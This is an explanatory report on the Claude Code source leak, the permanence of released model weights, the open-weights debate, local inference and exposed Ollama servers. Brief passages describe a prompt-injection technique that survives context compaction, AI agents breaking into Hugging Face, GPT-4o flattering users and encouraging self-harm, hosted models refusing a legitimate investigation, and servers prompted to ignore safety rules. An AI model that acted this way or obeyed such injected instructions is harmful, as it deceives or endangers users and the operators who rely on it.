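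Some programmers rewrote the software instead of copying it. Sigrid Jin, a student developer, published a version called Claw Code, first in Python and later in Rust. heise's *Claude Code unintentionally open source* (2026) reported that what appeared to be a Python rewrite had replaced a mirror of the leaked code in one repository. PiunikaWeb (2026) judged that rewrites looked safe from copyright complaints, at least in theory. That depends on how they were made, because American copyright law does not protect the ideas in a program but can treat a close translation as a copy.

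Criminals used news of the Claude Code leak to spread malware. Researchers at the security company Zscaler found a repository called "Leaked Claude Code" that promised a version with paid features unlocked and no message limits. The download installed one program that steals information such as saved passwords and another that routes strangers' internet traffic through the victim's computer. Before it was removed, the repository appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code" (Help Net Security, *Claude Code source leak exploited to spread malware*, 2026).

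The attackers did not need Anthropic's code for this scheme. According to Trend Micro, they had probably been running it since February under the names of more than 25 other products, and they switched to Claude Code's name within a day of the leak. Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related names, created within a week of the leak, and confirmed malware in two. Most of the others may have been harmless, though some could have contained malware that was not confirmed.

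Another warning was probably a false alarm. Building the leaked code requires several smaller packages that Anthropic used internally. Someone registered five of their names on npm with empty packages, and a researcher warned that the owner could later add malware, which would install itself on the computers of people building the code. The Hacker News later reported that the owner appeared to be Anthropic, which had reserved the names to prevent such an attack.

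### The takedown and its numbers

On the day of the leak, Anthropic sent GitHub a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the American law that copyright owners use to have websites remove infringing material. The notice named a repository posted by the user nirholas and 96 of its forks, according to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

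According to *A Better DMCA Process*, GitHub normally separates forks that a complaint doesn't identify from the rest of the network, so that it doesn't disable them needlessly. PiunikaWeb reports that GitHub made an exception because the network contained more than 100 repositories and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed to the same extent as the original.

That claim was wrong for this network. The nirholas repository was in the same network as Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which people were free to fork, so GitHub disabled legitimate forks along with the leaked code. One developer lost a fork that contained only skills (instructions for the agent), examples and documentation.

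Cherny said the wider takedown was unintentional. *Anthropic took down thousands of GitHub repos* (2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew most of the complaint, limiting it to the one repository and the 96 named forks, and that GitHub restored the others. Those 97 repositories were about 1.2% of the ones GitHub had disabled.

Many of the 8,100 repositories never held the leaked code, so GigaLaw's early report, *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code*, overstated the number of copies in those repositories when it gave a figure of more than 8,000 "copies and adaptations". But 97 may be too low, because people could have made more forks after Anthropic drew up its list, and the list did not cover copies elsewhere.

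Published fork counts are much higher and conflict with one another. *Inside Claude Code* gives more than 40,000, the post on wshoffner.dev 41,500, and The Hacker News 82,000 for a single repository. None of these can describe the network that GitHub disabled, which had "8.1K repositories" according to GitHub's record of the notice, as quoted in APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. They may instead describe the mirror that became a rewrite. Futurism reports almost 100,000 forks for Claw Code. If that repository began as a mirror, the total would include forks of both Anthropic's code and its replacement. The figure of about 8,100 is the most reliable because it records an action GitHub took, but it measures the reach of the takedown, not the spread of the code.

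### What a rival gains from a harness without its model

Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to Business Standard. Axios called the leak a "free engineering education" for competitors.

The code contained working solutions to problems that every maker of such an agent faces. For example, a long programming job produces far more text than a model can read at once. *Inside Claude Code* describes how the harness keeps a short index of its notes in view and opens the notes only when the agent needs them. As a conversation nears the limit, the harness replaces the most recent session with a structured summary. A competitor could have worked out a similar scheme by trial and error, but the leak showed the one Anthropic had settled on.

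The gain was probably still modest, and Axios concluded that the leak "won't sink Anthropic". Customers already had the compressed program on their computers, and Axios notes that outside developers had reverse-engineered Claude Code before the leak. Open-source harnesses such as OpenCode were also available. A rival has to supply its own model, which may respond differently to instructions written for Claude. Claude Code is also updated frequently, so a single leaked version soon goes out of date.

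Later similarities between products do not show whether competitors used the leaked code. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had grown more alike, and that Codex had adopted Claude Code's plugin format. But outside developers have to know a plugin format to write plugins, so OpenAI did not need a leak to copy it. Companies with a capable model but little experience of building agents around it probably had the most to gain from the leak. A leading competitor had already solved many of the same problems, and a company without a good model could not make up for that with a better harness.

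The leak did more damage to features that worked only while they were secret. Claude Code could add descriptions of nonexistent tools to its requests, so that a competitor collecting the traffic to train its own model would also collect false information. Competitors who know what to look for can try to filter it out. The security company Straiker warned that attackers could also study how the harness shortens long conversations and write malicious instructions that survive the shortening and keep influencing the agent.

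## Why a released copy cannot be recalled

After the Claude Code leak, GitHub disabled thousands of repositories at Anthropic's request, but copies survived on other sites. A developer that wants to withdraw a model's weights faces the same difficulty, whether the weights leaked or the developer published them and later regretted it. The argument that it cannot withdraw them completely has four premises:

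1. Copies of the weights are exact, and making one is cheap.
2. Anyone who holds a copy can run it without the developer.
3. Nobody has a full list of the holders.
4. One surviving copy is enough to restore the supply.

If all four hold, a developer can never be sure that it has removed every copy, and missing one may undo its work. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight release "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has released. Some of them work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models and so has a commercial reason to play down the problem.

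### How long copying takes

The time needed to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the connection. The Gemini Nano file in Chrome is about four gigabytes, or 32,000 megabits. At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, the transfer takes a little over five minutes. A very large model may fill a terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, which takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit a second.

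| File size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 GB | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 100 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

These are best cases, since busy servers and shared lines slow real transfers. But if everyone who has the terabyte file sends it to one new person every 2.2 hours, one copy becomes 1,024 in about 22 hours. A torrent can be even faster because its users share the pieces they have while they wait for the rest.

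The thousandth copy of a model works as well as the first. Torrent software checks each piece against a hash, a short code calculated from the original data, and downloads the piece again if it doesn't match.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Anyone willing to leave a computer running for a day can download a terabyte file over an ordinary home connection, though the inconvenience will put off people who are merely curious.

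### Running a copy without the developer

A developer can correct a model that it hosts, but not a copy that someone else has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI corrected GPT-4o, a model it hosted. OpenAI updated the model in April 2025, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the previous version. Users did not have to install anything, because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled.

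OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b because it had published the model's weights. Casper and colleagues report that people and programs were downloading the model from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If someone had found a fault in it as serious as GPT-4o's, OpenAI could have deleted the download page and published a corrected version, but everyone with a copy would have decided separately whether to switch.

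Whether someone who holds a copy installs a corrected version depends on what they want from the model. A hospital that learns of a dangerous fault has good reason to install the correction, while a fraudster has no reason to replace a model that cooperates with one that refuses. Voluntary updates can therefore fix mistakes that users dislike, but they do little to remove abilities that some users want to keep.

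The second premise is weakest for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining these models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect misuse to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Other holders have to rent machines, and a cloud company can refuse a customer or report one to the police. Cloud companies therefore gain some of the control that the developer gave up.

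High hardware costs limit who can use a released model at first, but they don't remove any copies. People can store the file until suitable machines become affordable, and compressed versions need less memory.

### Unknown holders

Hugging Face's download counts are a poor guide to how many people or organizations hold a copy of a model. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts, while an engineer may download it once and share it with a whole company. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b could therefore represent far fewer lasting copies, or conceivably more. Developers know even less about what happens after a download. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that companies behind open-weight models have no idea how people are using them.

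Some people keep their copies offline, where no online search could find them. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*, users discussed how to prepare for restrictions on Hugging Face. One stored files on portable hard drives, sealed the drives in plastic bags with a drying agent and took them to another location. If talk of restrictions prompts people to make backups, announcing a withdrawal may increase the number of copies a developer has to find.

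The more copies of a model exist, the less likely a recall is to remove them all. If a recall removes each copy with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that it removes all n copies is r^n. When r is 99%, that chance is about 95% for five copies but 5% for 300. If 1% of one month's downloads of gpt-oss-120b became separate, lasting copies, there would be 30,000 of them, and a recall that destroyed 99.9% would still leave about 30.

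The same formula shows when a recall might succeed. If a developer gave the weights to five organisations and acts before any of them passes the file on, it knows whom to ask. It still has to take their word that no forgotten backup exists, but it has a real chance of succeeding. This case is the only objection that defeats the argument outright, and it applies only to small groups of known recipients. After a public release or a leak to a torrent, the developer no longer has a list of everyone who holds the weights.

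### How one copy restores the supply

On 25 August 2025, Microsoft published VibeVoice, a system that turns text into long recordings of speech. Microsoft removed the code after it found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent" (Microsoft, 2025), but a volunteer had already made a backup. According to the volunteer's notice on PyPI (2025), a public registry of software packages, Microsoft deleted the larger VibeVoice model from Hugging Face and the code from GitHub on 4 September. The volunteer offered the code as it had stood about two days before the deletion and uploaded the models to Hugging Face again. Unofficial code for training the model further was available two days after the deletion.

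Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice after ten days, but people could still get it from the same website because one person outside the company had made it available again. The withdrawal may have reduced the number of people who used the model, but the case does not show how many would have used it if Microsoft had left it up.

When a host bans a model, users can upload their copies to another site. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, banned models built to imitate real people. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face.

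Hugging Face is so large that its decisions matter more than Civitai's. The German broadcaster DW cites Nvidia's figures of over 18 million users and more than three million models. Nvidia announced in September 2026 that it was buying the company for about $12.9 billion. noze's *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, a company blog post, notes that Hugging Face's download library uses the company's own site by default. Many programs therefore look for models there unless they are set to use another source. If Hugging Face removed a model, it could stop a large share of new downloads at once.

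Volunteers have tried to reduce this dependence. According to 0dev's *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models*, a brief item on a site that summarises technology news, they set up BitTorrent archives of openly released models in the summer of 2026, partly because of speculation about Hugging Face's future. At least one archive used Hugging Face's servers as a source for the files, so it was not fully independent of the company. But once a few participants have the whole file, a torrent can continue without that source.

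Takedowns and bans still help, because most people give up when a download becomes hard to find. This matters most when the harm comes from many casual users, such as thousands of people making sexual images of others without their consent, since every user who gives up means fewer victims. Takedowns and bans do little to prevent a serious attack by one skilled group, because that group can find a surviving copy.

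Time can also make a surviving copy less important. Miqu was already out of date when it leaked, and few people would now choose the original LLaMA over its successors. In cybersecurity, an old model becomes less dangerous as companies repair the flaws it can find. But the model keeps its abilities. Instructions for making a poison are just as useful ten years later, and a model that wrote convincing scam messages in 2023 can still write them. An old copy may also be the best model available to someone whose requests the newest hosted models refuse.

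Dependence on a few hosts and the cost of hardware slow the spread of a released model but do not stop it. As the model ages, its developer may no longer need to recall it if it can no longer do much harm. This is a reasonable hope when the model is used to attack defences that keep improving, but not when it provides knowledge that stays dangerous.

### The open-weights letter of July 2026

A developer that cannot undo a release needs good reasons for making one. Companies argued about those reasons in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American ones. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the release triggered an industry campaign to defend open weights. American officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese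 open-weight models.

The campaign's main document is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. Nvidia, Meta and Palantir were among the first to sign. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models. Willison counted 235 signatories by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

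The signatories accept that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they still oppose prohibition. They argue that attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and study attacks. They add that a wide community can examine an open model and repair its weaknesses, whereas closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

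Hugging Face had given an example of the defensive use eight days earlier. In July 2026, AI agents broke into its systems and stole several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to examine the attackers' log, which had more than 17,000 entries, with leading hosted models. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. This analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and did not send the attackers' data or the stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

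The case is good evidence that a model run on an organization's own machines can help in an emergency. Nobody could cut Hugging Face off from its copy during the investigation, whereas the American government's order had cut ENISA off from Mythos Preview the month before. The inability to recall a released copy also protects legitimate users from losing a tool they depend on. But Hugging Face's business is sharing open models, and it did not need anyone else to have GLM-5.2. A hosted service with looser safeguards for approved investigators might also have done the analysis, although Hugging Face would then have had to send the sensitive data outside the company. Hugging Face wrote that the experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

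It is also unclear whether small organisations could have done the same, since hardware costs limit defenders as well as attackers. Under the disclosure, one reader asked whether a company without a server full of the most powerful chips could defend itself this way. Another replied that four of Nvidia's small Spark computers would run GLM-5.2 well enough, but gave no test results.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the attack. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the agents were OpenAI's. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, argues that the incident counts against keeping AI in a "walled garden", because it did not involve open weights. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks closed models are safe by default. However, OpenAI could stop the model behind those agents because it was still running it, and no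 developer has that control over a copy that someone else is running.

The transparency claim holds for finding faults, but less well for fixing them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best of its time. The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, where public scrutiny leads to corrections that most users want to install. But a model's most dangerous users may prefer the faulty version.

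Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on Anthropic's website that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and accepted that they widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. He thought banning American businesses from using them would not reduce misuse, because legitimate American businesses are not the likely misusers. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

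Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried especially about biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. He has the better argument here, because a software company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate a population that fast. The signatories' argument is based on cybersecurity and does not apply to every other danger.

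Both sides have money at stake. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips when thousands of companies run their own models. Critics accused Anthropic of protecting its closed-model business. These interests are a reason to check both sides' claims, but they don't determine which are true.

### Marginal risk

A published model that can do something harmful may not make the world much more dangerous, because people may already have other ways to do the same thing. The marginal risk of a release is the risk with the release minus the risk without it.

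Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 attempts at some crime succeed without AI and 14 succeed with the open-weight models already available. If a new model would raise that to 15, its release adds one success per 1,000 attempts. Comparing the new model with no AI would overstate the effect of the release as five, and counting every success by its users would overstate it as 15.

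The comparison favours openness when similar weights are already public, but much less when the only similar models are hosted, because a host can notice abuse and close the account. CBS News reports that in 2026 Anthropic closed the accounts of people it found using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. A published model of equal ability gives such people reliable access that they would not otherwise have.

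Toh and Jain report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) that the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act as they improved. Its conclusion about restrictions may not apply to the models of 2026, because open-weight models have improved along with closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six to twelve months.

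The risk of releasing a model's weights is hard to estimate because it keeps changing after release. Users may find ways to get more out of the same weights or remove the safeguards, while society may get better at resisting attacks. A host can restrict access if it finds that it underestimated the danger, but a developer that publishes the weights has to judge the risk correctly beforehand. Tse and colleagues therefore want warning thresholds to be more cautious for open models than for closed ones.

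Small marginal risks can also add up. In the invented example, five developers might each publish a model that adds one success per 1,000 attempts. Each could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total from 14 to 19. Each released model becomes part of what is already available, so the next developer compares its own model against a higher baseline.

Competition makes releases harder to prevent. A developer may argue that a rival will publish a similar model in six months anyway, so its own release only brings the danger forward by that much. If the prediction is right, the argument holds, and it matters much less that the release is permanent. But the rival can make the same prediction about the developer, and both may then publish a model that neither would have published alone.

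## How models reach new kinds of device

A copy of a model is useful only to someone with a machine that can run it. Developers usually design large language models for servers with several expensive graphics chips, yet people now run language models on laptops, phones and hobbyists' circuit boards. Some of these models were small from the start, while programmers shrank others and rewrote the inference code to work on ordinary processors. Vendors also install small models on their customers' devices, as Google did with Gemini Nano in Chrome.

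### How much memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold the weights in memory. The space they take up depends on how many parameters the model has and how many bits the file uses for each one. A byte is eight bits, so:

parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 = bytes

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 GB of memory, which is more than many laptops have free. At 4 bits per weight, it needs 3.5 GB, which fits on most laptops and many phones.

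| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 7 GB | 3.5 GB |
| 13 billion | 26 GB | 13 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 175 billion | 350 GB | 175 GB | 87.5 GB |
| 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 2.8 TB | 1.4 TB |

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need 350 GB of memory, or five graphics chips with 80 GB each. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, put the price of such chips at more than $8,000 each. If the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA was as good as GPT-3, as Meta's tests suggested, it provided the same level of ability in 26 GB, a reduction by a factor of about 13. Compressing the parameters from 16 bits to 4 saves only another factor of four. Better training of small models therefore did more than compression to bring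 GPT-3's abilities to a laptop.

The largest models remain out of reach. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters needs 1.4 TB of memory at 4 bits per parameter, or 18 of those 80 GB chips. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each word, which reduces computation, but the machine still has to keep the rest available.

Besides the weights, the program keeps in memory intermediate results for every token (a word or part of a word) in the conversation, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 layers, and in each layer the program keeps two lists of 4,096 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that makes 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about half a megabyte per token. A conversation of 2,048 tokens, the longest this model could handle, adds about 1 GB.

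Memory also limits speed, because an ordinary computer's processor has to read almost all of the model's weights to produce each token. If a laptop can read 100 GB a second from memory, it can produce at most 25 tokens a second with a 4 GB model file, or seven with a 14 GB file. Compressing the weights therefore makes the model faster as well as smaller. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?* (2023) gives an actual speed of about 16 tokens a second for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on a MacBook Pro, which is faster than most people read.

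### Storing weights with fewer bits

Quantisation replaces each weight with the nearest value on a short list. With four bits per weight, the list has 16 values. A simple method takes a small group of weights, chooses a scale for the group, divides each weight by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. The file stores the whole numbers and each group's scale, and the inference software multiplies each number by its scale when it runs the model.

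Suppose a group consists of the weights 0.70, −0.32, 0.11 and −0.04. If the method allows whole numbers from −7 to 7, it can set the scale by dividing the largest weight by 7, which gives 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.10 | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.32 | −3.2 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

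A model multiplies its weights by inputs and adds up the results. With inputs of 1, 2, 3 and 1, the original weights give 0.35 and the restored ones give 0.40. The third weight's error partly cancels the other two errors. Because a real model adds up thousands of such products at a time, much of the error cancels, but not all.

An unusually large weight makes this method less accurate for the others. If the first weight were 7.0, the scale would be 1.0 and the other three weights would all round to zero. Programs therefore divide the weights into small groups, each with its own scale, which the file must also store. If 32 weights share a 32-bit scale, the file needs five bits per weight instead of four. This is why real 4-bit files are larger than the memory rule predicts. Willison gave 4 GB for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and just under 8 GB for the 13-billion-parameter version, compared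 with 3.5 GB and 6.5 GB under the rule.

Quantisation rounds a model's weights, and nobody can recover the originals from the smaller file alone. In March 2023 llama.cpp's developers could not yet tell how much this affected the quality of the text, according to an early description of the program preserved in *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a later survey of AI servers exposed on the internet, found that 4-bit formats made up 72% of the quantisations it saw, and 16-bit formats 19%. That does not prove the loss in quality is small, because some of those users had no room for a larger file.

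### LLaMA on laptops, a phone and a Raspberry Pi

When LLaMA's weights leaked on 3 March 2023, people could already run the smaller versions on one powerful consumer graphics card. Owners of ordinary laptops had to wait until 10 March, when Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a new version of LLaMA's inference code. Meta had written its code for machines with Nvidia graphics chips, while Gerganov used C and C++, which can be compiled for almost any processor. His stated goal was to run the model on a MacBook with 4-bit quantisation.

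His program did not include LLaMA's weights, which users had to find for themselves, but it made the leaked files useful to many more people.

Willison ran the 7-billion-parameter model on his laptop the same night and the 13-billion one the next morning. His notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, show that he had far more memory than either model needed. Ars Technica reporters soon ran the smaller model at a reasonable speed on a MacBook Air, a much more common machine, according to an extract in Slashdot's *You Can Now Run a GPT-3 Level AI Model On Your Laptop*.

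Others tried weaker devices. On 12 March Artem Andreenko posted that he had the 7-billion-parameter model running on a Raspberry Pi 4, a small single-board computer with 4 GB of memory, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March Anish Thite posted a video of the same model running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A 100-word answer is roughly 130 tokens, so it would have taken about 22 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and nearly an hour on the phone. The Raspberry Pi was probably so slow because the model file took up almost all its memory, so it had to keep fetching data from much slower storage.

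These two ports showed that the model could run on cheap hardware, but it ran too slowly for regular use. The software improved quickly. *How is LLaMa.cpp possible?*, also from March 2023, gives a speed of one token a second for a Pixel 5, an older phone than Thite's. That is 26 times as fast as Thite's result, although the two users may have set up their phones differently. By then llama.cpp came with instructions for Android phones, which involved building the program with Google's development kit and copying it to the phone with the model file.

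Willison expected LLaMA itself to do little more than prove that local language models were feasible, unless Meta relaxed its licence. Four months later, Meta released Llama 2 under a more relaxed licence. Models from the Llama family were the most common in the SentinelLABS survey.

### Shared file formats and installers

In March 2023 a user of llama.cpp had to compile the program, convert Meta's files and then quantise them. Each step could go wrong, and most people who had never programmed would have given up.

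Gerganov's project later removed most of this work by adopting a shared file format called GGUF, which puts a model's weights, its vocabulary and the settings needed to run it into a single file. One person can quantise a model and upload the result, and everyone else can download a file that works immediately on Windows, a Mac or a phone. The person who converts the model needs no connection to its developer.

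Installers made running a model easier still. Ollama, the best known, downloads and starts a model with one typed command. According to The Hacker News, it also manages models and works on Windows, macOS and Linux. Users no longer need to know what quantisation is, because Ollama usually downloads a 4-bit version by default.

This convenience has led people to use the same few files. SentinelLABS found the 4-bit format Q4_K_M on 48% of the servers it surveyed, and Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common model families by every count it used. It warned that a flaw in how the software handles a popular format could affect a large share of these machines at once. It reported no such flaw, but the warning is reasonable because flaws in other widely used software have repeatedly affected many machines at once.

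Willison has written that ggml.ai, Gerganov's organisation behind the llama.cpp software for running local models, has joined Hugging Face, the main place where people download those models. Since llama.cpp is open source, its users could keep using their existing copies if the new owner changed direction.

### What small models could do in late 2026

By late 2026 a small model on a laptop could do short, well-defined jobs quite reliably, but it planned badly. The best measurements come from *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026), by researchers at Nvidia and the Army Cyber Institute, an American military research centre. They tested the Gemini Nano model that comes with Chrome on a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. The model processed a prompt in about 1.4 seconds on the graphics chip and about 3.7 seconds on the main processor.

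In one test, Gemini Nano sorted 250 photographs into ten categories and got 98% right. This was an easy test, since the categories were as different as a church and a golf ball. In another, the model had to call software tools correctly, which every agent must do, and it scored 86% overall. It succeeded 90% of the time when it had one tool and 92% when it had several. When none of the tools suited the request, it correctly declined 75% of the time and otherwise made up a plausible call.

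Fleshman and Lucas then had the model carry out a simulated multi-step task on a computer without help. It finished in 60% of trials when given only a general goal. It did the individual steps well enough but wasted many of its permitted actions repeating completed work. It finished in 41 of 50 trials (82%) when given a numbered plan and a checklist that the harness kept up to date.

This is difficult partly because errors build up. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will complete all ten steps of a task only about 35% of the time. A harness can help by letting the model try again and by keeping notes for it. Gemini Nano needed the notes because a session could hold only 9,216 tokens, or roughly 7,000 words, including tool output. It was also poor at finding buttons in a screenshot and often gave the wrong location with confidence.

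The results come from one model on one laptop, and Fleshman and Lucas considered that model far weaker than the leading hosted models. Many people run larger models at home. In the SentinelLABS survey, models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were the most common, appearing on 26% of servers. At 4 bits per parameter, a 14-billion-parameter model needs 7 GB before working memory, so it just about fits on a good consumer graphics card. Such models can probably do more than Gemini Nano, but SentinelLABS only recorded which models it found, without testing them.

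### The exposed Ollama servers

People who install Ollama usually mean to use it themselves. In January 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys reported that over 293 days they had found 175,108 publicly accessible Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

Ollama's developers set it to listen by default only on localhost, the address a computer uses to connect to itself, so requests from other machines never reach it. SentinelLABS points out that changing one setting opens the program to the network. On each exposed machine, the operator or an installation script must have made that change. Some operators probably wanted to reach the model from a phone or another room and did not realise that the whole internet could reach it too. Others may have rented a cloud server, where anything that listens on the network is public unless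 a firewall blocks it.

The total of 175,108 overstates how many servers were available at any one time. SentinelLABS saw 36% of the hosts only once. The 13% it saw more than 100 times, a persistent group of about 23,000, accounted for nearly 76% of its observations. If the survey told hosts apart by their internet addresses, it may also have counted some home computers more than once, because many providers periodically change their customers' addresses.

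More than 48% of the hosts advertised tool use, which SentinelLABS took as a sign that they could run code and operate other systems. It called the combination of tools, open access and weak authentication the most serious risk in the survey. But the label indicates only that a model on the host can produce tool calls. The Ollama server normally returns each call to the program that sent the prompt, and that program decides whether to carry it out. A tool call therefore does not by itself give a stranger who prompts an exposed server access to the owner's files. The danger is real where the owner has connected the model to private documents or other software, but the survey could not count how many owners had done so.

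Nearly all these models were probably open-weight ones that their developers had released for anyone to download, so strangers who used them mainly gained free use of someone else's computer. The Hacker News relays a report by the company Pillar Security on criminals who searched for exposed AI servers, checked the quality of their answers and resold access at a discount. The owners paid for the electricity, and any abuse appeared to come from their addresses.

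SentinelLABS found 201 hosts with standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safety rules. The true number may be higher, because SentinelLABS could see only the instructions that servers revealed. Even so, 201 is a small share of the 175,108 hosts, and most of the operators seem to have been careless rather than malicious.

An operator can end the exposure in a minute by restoring the default setting, but it is much harder for anyone else to do so. About 32% of the hosts were on the networks of the largest cloud companies, which can contact a customer or disconnect a machine. Another 32% were on home and telecom networks, where security researchers often cannot find out who owns the computer. The models' developers have no control over the hosts in either group.

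### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Ollama's users chose to install a model, and some of them exposed it by accident. Google meant Gemini Nano to be on Chrome users' computers, where it helps write text, summarise pages and detect scams, but most of those users had chosen only a browser. Many owners learned of the model only from Alexander Hanff's complaint in the spring of 2026.

Hanff tested whether Chrome would install the model without anyone taking action. He used a browser profile controlled by an automated program, which visited websites but never used Chrome's AI features. He reported on That Privacy Guy that the Mac's log of file changes showed Chrome creating the model's folder on 24 April. The finished file, about 4 GB, was in place fourteen and a half minutes later.

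Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) describes the process a little differently, saying that the download normally starts when a program first calls one of the browser's AI functions. In new profiles with scam detection switched on, however, a website can start the download just by checking whether the model is available. Hanff's profile was new and was visiting many sites, so one of them may have started the download. He blamed a background-download setting that he found in the profile, but neither explanation involves asking the owner.

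Chrome first measures the speed of the computer's graphics chip. It then downloads a version with about 4 billion parameters to stronger machines or 2 billion to weaker ones. It downloads nothing to machines that don't meet its requirements. By the memory rule, a 4 GB file with 4 billion parameters has room for 8 bits per parameter. Google may have compressed the weights less than many hobbyists do, or the file may contain components besides the weights.

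Hanff argued that Google had broken European privacy law, which generally requires a company to get consent before storing information on a user's device. The law exempts storage that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has requested, but Hanff argued that this exemption does not apply because Chrome works without the model. He wanted Google to ask users before installing the model, or at least wait until someone used a feature that needed it. Google does not publish the number of devices that received the model, so Hanff used a range of 100 million to 1 billion as an illustration.

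Google replied that the model supported scam detection and developer tools without sending users' data to the cloud. Its statement, in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), added that Chrome removes the model when a computer runs short of resources. In February 2026 Google had also begun rolling out the off switch in Chrome's settings, which removes the model and stops further downloads. The reporter found the switch on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook with the same version of Chrome, so some owners apparently still could not use it at the time of the complaint.

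Local models have a good privacy argument in their favor, since text that stays on the computer cannot leak from a server, but the argument applies only to features that use the local model. Hanff pointed out that the "AI Mode" button in Chrome's address bar, which is much easier to notice than those features, sends questions to Google's servers. An owner who knew that Chrome had installed a model could easily assume that the button used it.

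Google also explained the download better after the criticism. *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that Google rewrote its help page in August 2026 to set out the requirements. These include a connection without a data limit, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). This partly answers Hanff's concern that 4 GB might use up a month's data allowance in poorer countries, though it does not establish whether Chrome had always checked for such a connection. The help page and the switch are useful to people who look for them, but everyone else still gets the model without making a choice. 9to5Google noted that Google advises outside developers to tell users how long such downloads will take.

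Google has more control over the copies of the model in Chrome than Meta had over LLaMA. Whenever Chrome starts, it checks for a new version of the model, downloads the whole file in the background and switches to it without interrupting the user. Chrome can also delete the model. If Google found a dangerous fault, it could replace the weights on most computers that still had Chrome without persuading each owner, but it could not reach computers that stayed offline.

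### Who else can use the browser's model

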